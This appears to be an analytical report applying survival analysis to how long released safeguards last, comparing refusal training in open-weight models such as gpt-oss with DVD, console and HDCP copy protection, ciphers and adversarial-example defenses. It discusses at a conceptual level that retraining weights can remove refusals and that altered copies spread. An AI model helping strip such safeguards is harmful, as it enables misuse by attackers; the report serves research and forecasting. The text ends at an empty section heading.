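# How long released AI safeguards last before they are broken, compared with copy protection, ciphers and adversarial-example defenses

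## What is being compared, and why the past might be a guide

In August 2025 OpenAI released two language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, as files that anyone could download and keep. It had trained both to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI acknowledged in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that determined attackers could retrain the models to get past those refusals, and that it would then be unable to add protections or revoke access. The larger model takes up 60.8 gibibytes, small enough for a cheap external drive. The smaller one takes up 12.8 gibibytes and runs on machines with as little as 16 gigabytes of memory.

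How long does a released AI safeguard last before someone publicly breaks it? The question is new for AI models, but a version of it has come up for years in the older fields of copy protection, cipher design and the defense of image classifiers against inputs made to fool them. In all three, outsiders have attacked protections after their release. How long those protections lasted offers a rough forecast for AI safeguards, provided the cases are similar enough.

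### Weights, refusals and hosting

A language model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, its weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the release of advanced models, defines them as "the fundamental numerical parameters that define a model's behaviour". During training, a computer adjusts the weights a little at a time, over an enormous body of text, until the model's output improves. The larger gpt-oss model has 116.8 billion weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

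Refusal training is a further round of the same adjustment, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests. OpenAI used it to make the gpt-oss models refuse a wide range of content, including illicit advice, and resist jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. This training changes the model's weights somewhat but adds no separate safeguard. The tendency to refuse is stored in the same weights as the model's knowledge of grammar and chemistry, so a person who can alter the weights can alter that tendency.

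Most people never get that chance, because they use hosted models. They send text to a company's servers and receive text back, and the weights stay with the company. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a hosting developer can do after launch: monitor use, limit its rate, detect odd activity, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and shut the model down. An open-weight model is one whose trained weights anyone can download, run and alter, and the developer loses every one of those powers over each downloaded copy. (Open-weight is a narrower term than open-source, since most developers who publish weights keep back the training code and data.)

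Kimi K3.1 Pro went from a hosted model to one with released weights within a fortnight. When Moonshot launched it on 23 October 2026, people could use it through the company's apps and programming interface, and the weights were due by 4 November (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Until the weights came out, Moonshot could have changed or withdrawn the model for every user. It can still stop serving the model, but it can't change or withdraw the copies people have downloaded.

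Download sites can still take a model down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts this as a significant barrier to casual malicious users, though a motivated person can find a copy that someone stored or posted elsewhere. A developer who publishes a corrected version also can't make anyone switch to it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) calls open-weight releases irreversible in this sense. Openness also has a benefit that affects the record of breaks. Many more outsiders can study a model and test it for weaknesses, so flaws are more likely to be found.

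### Three older fields

Copy protection guards a film, song or game against the customer who paid for it. The seller typically encrypts the work and gives a player or program the key, along with rules about what the customer may do, and trusts it to obey them. The writer and campaigner Cory Doctorow pointed out in a talk to Hewlett-Packard engineers, *drm talk for hp research* (2005), that the attacker is also the intended recipient. The key has to be in the customer's home for the work to play. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier wrote more generally in a November 2006 blog post, under *Entries Tagged "DRM"*, that anyone who wants to control secrets inside a device that somebody else controls "has a very difficult security problem".

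A cipher protects the content of a message from an eavesdropper. The sender and receiver are on the same side, and the attacker is a third party who has the scrambled text but not the key. Designers usually publish the whole method and keep only the key secret, so outsiders can look for flaws before anyone relies on the cipher. A cipher's task is also modest, because it doesn't have to control what the receiver does with the message. When a shopper sends a card number to an online store, the cipher protects the number only on its way there.

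Adversarial-example defenses protect a machine-learning model's accuracy against people who choose its inputs. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, define an adversarial example broadly as an input that an attacker has intentionally designed to make the model err. The best-known kind is a photograph altered too slightly for a person to notice, which an image classifier then mislabels. They also describe real attackers, such as pirates who crop or re-film a pay-per-view boxing match so that an automated copyright filter fails to recognise it. But they complain that most papers proposing defenses have studied abstract games unconnected to any specific security concern. This matters when using the field's record as a guide, because the people who break these defenses are mostly other researchers, working within rules set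 by the defense's designers.

### The defender moves first

In each of these fields, the defender settles on a design and releases it, and the attacker then studies it for as long as the effort seems worthwhile.

It matters a great deal whether the attacker or the defender moves first. If the attacker had to commit first to a fixed procedure for producing trick images, the defender could collect samples of those images and train a new model that handles them better, as Gilmer and colleagues point out. In his lecture *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), the machine-learning researcher Ian Goodfellow dismissed this version of the game with "This is easy, just train on the attacks". When the defender moves first, the attacker has the advantage. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) call an attack adaptive when the attacker constructs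 it after the defense has been completely specified and uses knowledge of that defense. Cryptographers have long judged ciphers against attackers who know the design, and *SoK: Analyzing Adversarial Examples* (2024) treats the order of play as the feature that connects adversarial examples with the formal security games of cryptography.

*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) describes the asymmetry between defender and attacker for open-weight models in terms of effort. The defender commits to a fixed defense before release, and the attacker then sees the weights and decides how long to retrain them. Training for longer doesn't help the defender, because the attacker can always choose a larger training budget in response.

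The first mover's defense can fail over time even if nobody studies it. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) showed this with Fawkes, a program that had been downloaded more than 500,000 times. Fawkes slightly alters a user's photographs before they are posted, so that a face-recognition system trained on them will misidentify the person later. Once a company has collected the photographs, the user can no longer change them, but the company can study the public program and train a system to resist it. A company that doesn't know Fawkes exists can also defeat it by running a better recognition method on the old photographs once someone invents one. Both approaches worked in the experiments. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues concluded that no arms race would follow, since an improved Fawkes does nothing for pictures already collected.

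A file of weights is in much the same position as those photographs. Its safeguards have to withstand today's retraining methods and any devised later, on hardware that keeps getting cheaper. The defender has a first-mover disadvantage because it commits before seeing the attack, while the attacker chooses the method, effort and timing. This disadvantage is smaller for people who use ciphers, because they can move future messages to another cipher when they learn that theirs is weak. An eavesdropper still keeps whatever he has already recorded. The developer of an open-weight model can improve the safeguards only in the next model.

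### The outside view

A forecaster could estimate how long a safeguard will last by studying how OpenAI trained the refusals, which attacks the company tried and how much computing power a determined attacker would need. Forecasters call this the inside view. For the outside view, a forecaster would instead take a set of comparable past cases, the reference class, and find how often or how soon the event in question happened among them. That frequency is the base rate.

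The terms "inside view" and "outside view" come from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his collaborators. EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* repeats an example from a 1993 paper by Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, in which a team estimates how long it will take to design a school curriculum. The team can take the inside view and consider its own plan and members, or take the outside view and find out how long earlier teams took. The two methods can give very different answers. LessWrong's *inside outside view* gives the example of a worker who completes a fifth of a project each day and so expects to finish in five days. If all of the worker's earlier projects ended just before the deadline, and the current deadline is thirty days away, the outside view gives an estimate of thirty days.

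Schneier's Law gives a particular reason to distrust the inside view in security. As Doctorow cites it in a talk republished by ChangeThis, the law says that anybody can invent a security system so clever that its inventor cannot think of a way to break it. When designers report that a new defense withstood every attack they tried, readers can't easily tell whether the defense is strong or the designers failed to think of the right attacks. Past cases avoid this difficulty because they show what happened when other people tried to break a defense.

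The particulars of a case are still useful. *From Nobel Prize to project management*, a paper on forecasting the cost of large construction projects, quotes the American Planning Association's 2005 advice that planners should use reference classes in addition to traditional methods. Planners who follow that advice would still use engineering estimates.

The standard objection is that the choice of reference class determines the answer. The encyclopedia entry *Reference class forecasting* gives the example of someone predicting how long a psychology textbook will take to write, who could average over all books, all textbooks, or only psychology textbooks. Each class is defensible, so a person who dislikes one result can propose another class, a habit known as "reference class tennis". The same problem arises with AI safeguards. A pessimist can choose copy protection, on the grounds that the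 attacker holds the protected object, as the buyer of a game does. An optimist can choose well-studied ciphers. A machine-learning researcher will probably think first of adversarial examples, because those defenses are also products of training.

Kahneman himself said there was no single right class, in an interview reproduced in Conversable Economist's *reference class forecasting an origin story from daniel kahneman* (2023). He deferred to Bent Flyvbjerg of Oxford as the expert, and supposed that Flyvbjerg would say to pick several classes and look at the statistics of each. If they roughly agree, the forecast is probably about right, and if they don't, "you need to do some more thinking". This advice supports consulting three fields instead of one, but it only partly answers the objection. When the classes disagree, the forecaster has to argue about which resemblances matter, such as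 who holds the key or whether the defender can issue a repair, and that is inside-view reasoning again, applied to the choice of class.

### Defense, release and break

In this report, a defense is a published or shipped measure meant to stop a stated kind of misuse or attack. It is released when outsiders can first get it, which is when a cipher or research paper is published, when a protected disc first goes on sale, or, for safeguards inside an open-weight model, when the weights are posted. A break is a public demonstration that a defense does not do what its makers claimed.

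Whether a safeguard counts as broken depends on what its developer claimed it would do. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot removed hacking-related data from its training. The released model solved 81.0 per cent of the tasks in Moonshot's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, against 90.5 per cent for a version that kept the data. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company's stated aim was only to avoid pushing the frontier of what open-weight models can do in this area, and it reported a score of 85.7 per cent for a rival open model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash. On those figures, the released model's score is consistent with Moonshot's claim.

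OpenAI conceded in advance that retraining could get past the gpt-oss models' refusals, so doing so contradicts nothing in the model card. The company also made a stronger claim. Its staff retrained gpt-oss-120b as an attacker might, and its safety advisory group concluded that even then the model did not reach the level OpenAI labels "High" for biological and chemical risk or for hacking. To disprove that claim, someone would have to show a retrained version that reaches that level.

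The word "public" also matters, because an intelligence service that reads a cipher in secret, or a criminal who strips a model's safeguards and tells no one, leaves no public date to record. The recorded date of a break is therefore the latest date on which the defense could have first failed.

Breaks also differ in how much they help an attacker. A theoretical break shows that an attack would take less work than the makers claimed, though perhaps still far more than anyone can do. Cryptographers treat such a shortcut as a serious weakness in a cipher even while every message it protects stays safe. In a demonstrated break, someone carries out the attack on the real defense and shows the result, though this may take rare skill or a laboratory's equipment. A practical break is one that ordinary users can repeat. For an open-weight safeguard, a demonstrated break must meet two conditions set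 out by Zloczower and colleagues. The altered model must comply with harmful requests, and it must keep its general ability, so an attack that removes the refusals but leaves a model that writes nonsense does not count.

With digital goods, a demonstrated break can quickly become a practical one. In *Microsoft Research DRM talk*, Doctorow argued that the average person doesn't have to defeat copy protection, only to search for a copy that someone more skilled has already unlocked. He was answering defenders of copy protection, who used to argue that it need only stop the average person. Altered model weights can spread in the same way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that many users lack the skill or the incentive to remove a model's safeguards, but one capable person who does so can post the result for the rest. Hosting sites can delete such copies under their terms of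 service, which keeps the altered model from some casual users but doesn't undo the demonstrated break.

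## How to measure how long a defense survives

Survival analysis, a set of methods medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, also works for released defenses. The data are the release date of each defense and the date of its first break, but some defenses will not have been broken yet. Calculating an average survival time without them discards some of the longest-lived cases, and treating today as the day they broke understates how long they last.

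### Survival and hazard

Let T be a defense's survival time, from its public release to its first public break. The survival function, S(t) = P(T > t), is the probability that the defense is unbroken at time t. It starts at 1 and never rises. If S(12) = 0.4, with time in months, then 40 per cent of comparable defenses last longer than a year.

The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that someone breaks a defense that has lasted until then. Measured monthly, it is the drop in the surviving share S during the month divided by S at the start of the month, or (S(t − 1) − S(t)) / S(t − 1). If S falls from 0.5 to 0.4 in a month, the hazard for that month is 20 per cent, even though attackers broke only a tenth of the original group.

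In the simplest model, the hazard is a constant, λ. The probability that a defense survives to time t is then S(t) = exp(−λt), as in radioactive decay, and the half-life is ln 2/λ, about 0.69/λ. With λ = 0.1 per month, half the defenses are broken within 6.9 months and three quarters within 13.9. The model is also memoryless, meaning that a defense that has survived for three years is as likely to survive another month as a new one. This is hard to believe if capable people have spent those three years attacking it.

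Constant hazard is still a common starting assumption, but its recent use in another field shows where it can go wrong. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed it for AI agents working on long tasks, measuring time by how long a person would need for the task. He withdrew the proposal in February 2026. Ord explains in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, which has an extra parameter k that equals 1 if the hazard is constant and is below 1 if it falls. For every AI model, k was below 1, typically near 0.6. Hamilton also tried the log-logistic curve, which fitted about equally well, but the two curves gave estimates that differed by a factor of twenty for the length of task at which an agent would succeed 99 per cent of the time. Data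 that are good enough to estimate a half-life may therefore be of very little use for estimating the extremes.

### Why the hazard falls with age

The hazard can fall even when no defense changes, so a falling hazard doesn't necessarily mean that defenses get stronger as they get older.

In an invented group of 100 defenses, half are weak, and attackers have a 50 per cent chance of breaking each one in any month. The other half are strong, and the chance is 2 per cent. In the first month attackers break about 25 weak defenses and one strong one, so the hazard for the group is 26 per cent. Only 25 of the 74 survivors are weak, so the hazard falls to 18 per cent in the second month. By the seventh month hardly any weak defenses remain, and the hazard is below 3 per cent.

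*A Compounded Probability Model for Decreasing Hazard and its Inferential Properties* (2020) credits Proschan with introducing this explanation in 1963. When two groups have different constant hazards, their combined hazard keeps falling towards the lower one, according to *A stochastic evolutionary model generating a mixture of exponential distributions* (2015).

The same arithmetic applies to a single defense whose strength nobody knows. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, supposes that the hazard is constant but could be anything from 0 to some maximum K, with every value equally likely. Averaging the survival curves over those values gives S(t) = (1 − exp(−Kt))/(Kt), which soon becomes roughly 1/(Kt). On that curve, something that has lasted two years has about an even chance of lasting two more, and something that has lasted ten has about an even chance of lasting another ten. Ord stresses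 that the object does not become less fragile over time; the observer's estimate changes because each year without failure is evidence against the high hazard rates.

A file of model weights stays the same while attacks improve, so it probably faces a rising hazard. Ord shows that long survival can still be a good sign when each object's hazard grows as a power of time, such as time squared. If the hazard grows exponentially, the effect disappears. It also fades if every member of the group has some minimum hazard, because survival can't then be evidence of a hazard below that minimum.

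A forecast for a newly released safeguard should use the hazard rate of new defenses. The low hazard rate of ten-year-old ciphers applies only to those that survived after attackers broke the weak ones, so it shouldn't be used for a cipher published last week.

### The Kaplan–Meier estimate

Statisticians most often estimate S(t) from actual cases, including unbroken ones, with a method that Kaplan and Meier published in 1958. It needs no assumption about the shape of the hazard. For each date with a break, the researcher counts the defenses at risk, which are those still unbroken and under observation just before that date. The researcher then calculates (1 − breaks/number at risk) for each break date up to t and multiplies the results to get S(t).

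A defense that is still unbroken when data collection ends is a censored case, meaning that only its minimum survival time is known. It counts as at risk until its last check, then drops out without being recorded as a break.

In an invented example with five defenses, attackers broke three, at 1, 3 and 6 months. The other two were unbroken when last checked, at 4 and 12 months.

| Month | Event | At risk | Multiply by | S(t) afterwards |
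|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Break | 5 | 4/5 | 0.8 |
| 3 | Break | 4 | 3/4 | 0.6 |
| 4 | Last check, unbroken | 3 | – | 0.6 |
| 6 | Break | 2 | 1/2 | 0.3 |
| 12 | Last check, unbroken | 1 | – | 0.3 |

The median survival time is the first point at which S(t) is 0.5 or lower, which here is 6 months. Dropping the two unbroken cases would leave 1, 3 and 6, with a median of 3 months. Counting their last checks as breaks would give a median of 4 months.

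A constant hazard can be estimated from the same five cases by dividing the number of breaks by the total time under observation. There were 3 breaks in 26 months, or 0.115 per month, which gives a half-life of 6.0 months. This is close to the median only by coincidence, because if the defense that fell at 6 months had survived, S(t) would never have dropped below 0.6 and there would be no median. The estimate also stops at the last observation, so these five cases provide no evidence about what happens after a year.

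The method assumes that defenses that leave observation early are as strong, on the whole, as those that stay. If companies tend to withdraw products just before an expected break, those products are recorded as unbroken when they leave, and the estimate comes out too high.

### Whether every defense falls eventually

Cryptographers have argued about how this survival curve behaves over long periods. Daniel J. Bernstein's *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes* (2023) describes a model in which p(M) is the probability that someone publicly breaks a system within M months, so the survival probability S(M) is 1 − p(M). The model lets p level off below 1, since some systems may have no feasible attack.

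If p(M) is the share of systems broken within M months and p(∞) is the share that are ever broken, the chance that a system still unbroken after M months will be broken later is (p(∞) − p(M)) / (1 − p(M)). For example, if 30 per cent of systems are broken within three years and 50 per cent are broken eventually, a system that survives three years has a 29 per cent chance of being broken later (0.2 divided by 0.7). Estimating p(∞) is difficult because records show p(M) only for periods as long as people have been watching, and the rest is extrapolation.

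Bernstein contrasts this with the model in Brown's *Layering diverse cryptography to lower future secret attack risks* (2021), which was meant to estimate how much risk a user avoids by encrypting data with several unlike systems at once, in case one has a secret or future weakness. In the model, every system is breakable, so p(∞) = 1. The probability that someone has found the break approaches 1 exponentially with time spent searching, at a rate specific to each system.

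Bernstein objects that no observation could count against the model, because one can attribute a break in the first year to a high rate, and forty years without a break to a low rate and too little time spent searching. Bernstein sees no obvious way to extend the model to make testable predictions.

A supporter of the claim that every defense eventually breaks could make it testable by fixing the rates of breaking in advance, for instance by requiring all systems of one type to have the same rate. The fraction still unbroken would then have to shrink on a predictable schedule. But if the supporter allows a spread of rates, including some very slow ones, the claim can't be tested. If a third of the systems in a group would take a thousand years to break, no one could watch long enough to distinguish them from unbreakable ones.

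Assuming that every defense will eventually be broken may still be sensible for someone who must keep records secret for fifty years, because being too cautious adds only a little computing. The disagreement between the two models hardly matters for a forecast about the first year or two after release, because both can fit the same early record and the forecast depends on S(12) or S(24).

### Three clocks

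So far t has meant months since release. This is the easiest measure to obtain, because the dates of releases and breaks are usually public, and it suits a developer who wants to know how soon a safeguard is likely to fail. But it also counts months when nobody is attacking the safeguard.

Attacker effort, in hours of skilled work or in computing power, is a better measure of a defense's strength than calendar time. If each hour of expert work has a 1 per cent chance of breaking a safeguard, the safeguard's half-life is 69 hours of work. If experts spend a total of 10 hours a month on each such safeguard, half will be broken within about seven months. At 100 hours a month, half will be broken within about three weeks. A calendar half-life measured on obscure products will therefore be too long for an equally strong safeguard on a famous product, which attracts more attacker effort.

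*Quantifying LLM Safety Degradation Under Repeated Attacks Using Survival Analysis* (Topol, 2026) and *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) applied survival analysis to attacks on language models, measuring survival in repeated attempts or successive strategies instead of months. Outside such experiments, the effort behind an attack is hard to reconstruct because people who break a defense rarely log their hours, though the UK AI Security Institute has published some attack times, and people who fail rarely publish anything. Even recorded hours are hard to compare. An hour from a specialist who broke a similar defense last year may be worth fifty from a newcomer, and there is no fixed rate for converting hours of thought into hours of computing.

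A third clock starts at the last serious attempt to break the defense. Suppose a defense was released two years ago, one team spent a week attacking it in the second month, and nobody has tried since. It has survived for 24 months by the calendar, but the only evidence of its strength is one week's work from 22 months ago, and attackers may have learned a good deal since then. In a Kaplan–Meier estimate of resistance to attack, it would be safer to treat this defense as censored at month 2 than at month 24. That requires a judgment about which attempts were serious, but counting every quiet month as a success also involves such a judgment, and it biases the estimate in the defense's favor.

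### Biases in the record

Attackers often choose defenses that look weak, and the defenses they examine and give up on don't appear in a list compiled from published attacks. Such a list will therefore give survival times that are too short. Starting from a list of releases drawn up before anyone knew the outcomes avoids this problem. Bernstein started with the 69 submissions that the US standards agency NIST posted in 2017 for its competition to find ciphers and signature systems that would resist quantum computers, then looked up what had happened to each.

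Even a complete list includes defenses that nobody has tested properly, and these look strong. Among previously unbroken submissions to NIST, attackers had by November 2023 broken 10 of the 28 that NIST kept for its second round and 2 of the 20 it dropped. One explanation Bernstein considers is that NIST favoured fast systems and that fast systems are weaker. Another is that cryptographers paid less attention to the dropped submissions and so missed flaws in them. Both could be true. He notes that some dropped designs closely resembled ones NIST kept, so attacks on the kept designs often applied to them too, which limits how much of the difference inattention can explain.

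Recent selections are also hard to judge, because if an agency or company keeps only unbroken defenses, its choices have a perfect record on the day it makes them. Bernstein left NIST's later rounds out of his study partly because attackers had had less time to show which choices were bad.

When someone breaks a defense and keeps the break private, the defense appears to last longer than it did. Software flaws give some idea of how large this error can be. Lillian Ablon's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND Corporation study, examined how long flaws stay hidden after someone finds them. It used records of more than 200 flaws from 2002 to 2016, 40 per cent of which were still unknown to the public, according to Federal Times' *New study on software vulnerabilities could be resource for policymakers* (2017). The average time from first private discovery to public disclosure was 6.9 years,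 according to Defense Daily's *RAND study finds zero day software vulnerabilities lifespan almost seven years*. It would be wrong to assume the same delay for every defense, because governments are tempted to keep flaws of this sort for their own use, while an academic who breaks another academic's defense has every reason to publish quickly.

Counting unclear cases as unbroken can also make defenses seem to last longer than they do. When the literature didn't settle whether an attack took little enough computation to count as a break, Bernstein classed the system as unbroken. He calls his results "currently-known-failure rates" and warns repeatedly that the real rates could be much higher.

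How long a defense survives depends on whether a patched version counts as a new defense. Suppose attackers break a product two months after release, the maker repairs it at once, attackers break the repaired version two months later, and a second repair is still unbroken eight months after that. This could be one defense that lasted two months, or three defenses that lasted 2 months, 2 months and at least 8 months. Bernstein faced this choice with Picnic, a signature system that attackers broke during the first round and whose designers then changed it to avoid the break. He counted the new version as a new system, so NIST's decision to keep it did not count as choosing a broken one. An earlier public list of the same submissions disagreed with his in a few places because it had followed the patched versions.

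The right measure depends on whether the developer can update copies already released. A company that can update every customer's copy may care about how long each version lasts. The developer of an open-weight model can't repair downloaded copies, so the relevant figure is the time to the first break of each release.

### When everything in the sample broke

Suppose a researcher finds five comparable defenses, each released more than a year ago, and attackers broke all five within a year of release. The raw break rate is 100 per cent, and the Kaplan–Meier curve ends at zero. Five cases are far too few to establish that a sixth defense has no chance of lasting a year, which is what these results imply if read literally.

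In the early nineteenth century, Pierre-Simon Laplace worked on the reverse of this problem, asking how likely the sun is to fail to rise tomorrow if it has risen every day so far. As Ord recounts, Laplace pictured an urn holding an unknown mixture of black and white balls, and treated every possible mixture as equally likely before the first draw. If k of the first n balls drawn were black, his rule gives a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) that the next ball is black. In effect, the rule adds one imaginary draw of each color to the real ones.

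If each black ball stands for a defense broken within a year, five breaks in five defenses give the next defense a 6/7, or 86 per cent, chance of being broken within a year. The chance rises to 92 per cent after ten breaks in ten and 95 per cent after twenty in twenty.

Under the same assumptions, after n breaks in n cases, the probability that the true one-year break rate is below r is r raised to the power n + 1. For five breaks in five cases, the probability that the rate is below 50 per cent is 0.5⁶, or under 2 per cent, but the probability that it is below 80 per cent is 26 per cent. Five out of five is therefore strong evidence that most defenses of this kind fail within a year, but weak evidence that nearly all of them do.

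Even that holds only if the five cases are independent and the researcher noticed them for some reason other than their having broken. Security failures are often not independent because of class breaks, in which one attack defeats every product that uses the same protection. In Bernstein's data, the four submissions in NIST's second round that used the same mathematical approach, rank-based codes, all fell together. If a single method defeated all five defenses in the example, they are closer to one case than to five, and Laplace's rule gives 2/3 for one case.

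## Copy protection on discs, game consoles and PC games

The buyer of an encrypted DVD has both the film and the key to decrypt it, which is stored in the player. The studio relies on the key being hard to find, but the customer can take the player apart and buy another if it breaks.

A game console is also designed to refuse any program that its manufacturer has not approved. Before running a program, the console checks the program's digital signature, a code that only the manufacturer can produce. The checking software could itself be forged, so an earlier program checks it, and this chain of checks starts with a small piece of code fixed in a chip at the factory. An owner who gets past one of these checks can often run their own software and sometimes copied games. The publisher of a PC game has even less control over the customer's computer, which will run almost any program the customer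 chooses.

### Film discs and video cables

CSS, the Content Scramble System, encrypts the films on DVDs. Shops in Japan began selling DVD players in November 1996. In October 1999 Jon Lech Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, and two anonymous collaborators released DeCSS, a program that decrypts the discs. They used a key from a software player whose maker had not hidden it well enough. Johansen said the aim was to watch DVDs on Linux, a free operating system that had no licensed player at the time. Norwegian courts acquitted him in 2003. The studios could not replace CSS, because the players people already owned could not read discs that used any other encryption.

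The designers of AACS, the Advanced Access Content System for HD DVD and Blu-ray, planned for attackers extracting a player's keys by letting the licensing body issue new discs on which those keys no longer work. HD DVD went on sale in Japan at the end of March 2006. That December someone using the name muslix64 posted a program that decrypted HD DVD films, and a version for Blu-ray followed in January 2007. The licensing body then changed the keys, but people reported extracting the replacement key from an advance copy about a week before discs with the new keys reached shops in May 2007.

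High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP) encrypts the picture as it travels through the cable from a player to a screen. Intel published version 1.0 in February 2000. In August 2001 the Dutch cryptographer Niels Ferguson announced that he had broken it but withheld the details for fear of prosecution under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which forbids getting around copy protection. In November 2001 Scott Crosby and four colleagues published a paper showing that the keys in different devices were so closely related that the system's master key could be worked out from them. The master key appeared online in September 2010, and Intel confirmed that it was genuine.

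| Scheme | Release | Public break | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSS (DVD) | November 1996 | October 1999 | 35 months |
| AACS (HD DVD) | March 2006 | December 2006 | 9 months |
| AACS (Blu-ray) | June 2006 | January 2007 | 7 months |
| HDCP, published analysis | February 2000 | November 2001 | 21 months |
| HDCP, master key | February 2000 | September 2010 | 127 months |

HDCP lasted 21 months if a published proof of weakness counts as a break, or more than ten years if someone has to produce the key. The 2001 paper counts as a public break, so the shorter figure applies. The longer figure isn't good evidence that HDCP was strong, because for the last few years of that decade pirates could copy films straight from the disc and had little reason to attack the cable.

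### A table of hacked devices

In December 2010, the console hackers bushing, marcan and colleagues (2010) presented *Console Hacking 2010* at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hackers' conference. It included a table of game consoles and other locked devices. The table gives the time hackers took to break each device and their reason for doing it. In the table, "homebrew" means programs that hobbyists write for a device without its manufacturer's approval.

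| Device | Year | Time to break | Hackers' aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlayStation 2 | 1999 | unknown | unknown |
| dbox2 (pay-TV receiver) | 2000 | 3 months | Linux |
| GameCube | 2001 | 12 months | homebrew |
| Xbox | 2001 | 4 months | Linux, homebrew |
| iPod | 2001 | under 12 months | Linux |
| Nintendo DS | 2004 | 6 months | homebrew |
| PlayStation Portable | 2004 | 2 months | homebrew |
| Xbox 360 | 2005 | 12 months | Linux, homebrew |
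| PlayStation 3 | 2006 | 4 years | homebrew, piracy |
| Wii | 2006 | 1 month | Linux |
| Apple TV | 2007 | 2 weeks | Linux |
| iPhone | 2007 | 11 days | homebrew, freeing the phone from one network |
| iPad | 2010 | 1 day | homebrew |

Before the hackers added the iPad and the PlayStation 3's four years, the table gave intervals for ten of these devices. They range from 11 days to 12 months, with a median of 3.5 months. The two additions do not change the median, because the iPad's time is below it and the PlayStation 3's is above it. The iPod's entry is vague, and if hackers broke it within two months, the median for the ten drops to 2.5 months.

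Of the twelve devices with a known or bounded interval, eleven were broken within a year. By Laplace's rule, the next comparable device has an 86 per cent chance of being broken within a year. The twelve cases aren't fully independent, because some of the same people worked on several of them and applied what they had learned from one console to the next. But the table's first version, from 2007, already included the PlayStation 3, with the entry "not yet", so its compiler had not listed only broken devices, as a list of published attacks would.

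That earlier version also gives a different time for the iPhone. *Playstation 3 Hacking*, a 2010 blog post by the person who presented the table in 2007, reprints both versions, and the iPhone's time is one month in the first and 11 days in the second. The two figures probably refer to different events. In the weeks after the phone went on sale in June 2007, hackers first reached its files, then ran their own programs on it, and by late August had unlocked it for use on other networks. The choice of milestone changes the iPhone's survival time almost threefold, but it does not affect the median of the ten devices, which depends only on the middle cases.

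The choice of milestone matters more for the Xbox 360, because it determines whether the table measures copy protection at all. The 12 months are the time until hobbyists could run their own software. A separate attack on the console's disc drive had already let people play copied games in 2006, and a games publisher would regard that as the break. One commenter on the blog post defended leaving the drive attack out because the table was about homebrew, but suggested that the drive could have its own row.

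The 2007 presenter saw a clear relation between the quality of a device's security and how long it lasted. The GameCube was an exception: its protection was weak, yet it survived for a year. *Playstation 3 Hacking* attributes this to the more powerful Xbox, which came out at about the same time and which most hackers worked on first. If so, few people were trying to break the GameCube's protection for much of those 12 months.

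Newer devices in the table were also hacked faster. The median time was 6 months for the seven devices from 2000 to 2005 that have a time listed, while the Wii, Apple TV, iPhone and iPad were all hacked within about a month. The blog post attributes the change to growing interest in hacking. Apple's products were also very popular, and the iPad ran a version of the iPhone's software, which hackers had by then been studying for almost three years. Using the median for the whole decade to forecast how long a new Apple device would last in 2010 would have given a far longer time than was realistic.

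### The PlayStation 3 and the missing motive

Sony released the PlayStation 3 in November 2006 with an option called "Other OS" that let any owner install Linux, and it sponsored a version of Linux for the console. The installed system could not use all the hardware, but hobbyists could run their own software on it. In September 2009 Sony introduced a slimmer model without the option. George Hotz, an American hacker known for his work on the iPhone, then began attacking the console. In January 2010 he got into its hypervisor, the software layer that supervises the operating system, but he did not turn this into a working hack. In April 2010 Sony released an update that removed Other OS from older consoles, and owners had to install it to play online. In August a commercial device appeared that let people run copied games and homebrew software.

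On these dates, the console lasted 38 months if Hotz's entry counts as the break, or 45 months if the break must be something customers could use. The "4 years" in the table is the second figure, rounded.

*Playstation 3 Hacking* argues that the console lasted so long because the people able to break it had little reason to. According to the post, hackers had attacked every other device in the table to run Linux or homebrew, and copied games were a side effect. Sony had already given them Linux on the PlayStation 3. Removing it created the motive, and according to the post, the console might never have been hacked if Sony had kept it. Bushing and colleagues therefore counted from the removal of Linux, and one of their later slides gives the time until the console was broken as 12 months.

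Readers of the post disagreed, some of them angrily. Several thought people hacked consoles for piracy, whatever they said about Linux. They pointed to the Xbox 360's disc drive and to the people who made money from chips that let a console play copies. The August 2010 device supports their case, because a company developed it for sale and advertised that it could run "backups". One reader doubted that anyone could have developed, tested and manufactured such a product in the four months after Sony's April update. This is a fair objection to the idea that the update prompted the device, but the slim model of the previous September could still have done so. The post itself concedes that piracy seems to have been a key motive this time.

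Another commenter replied that people had shown demand for Linux by continuing to work on bringing Other OS back after the hack allowed copied games. Anyone interested only in piracy could have stopped at that point.

The PlayStation 3 may also have been hard to break. The table lists encrypted and signed software, a hypervisor and a separate protected processor among its defenses. But the Xbox 360 had nearly as many listed defenses, and hobbyists got their own software onto it in 12 months, the same time that the PlayStation 3 lasted after Sony closed it to Linux. This suggests that the missing motive explains at least part of the delay. However, the comparison covers only two consoles, and people could have been learning about the PlayStation 3 during the three years when it could run Linux.

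### Twelve years for the Xbox One

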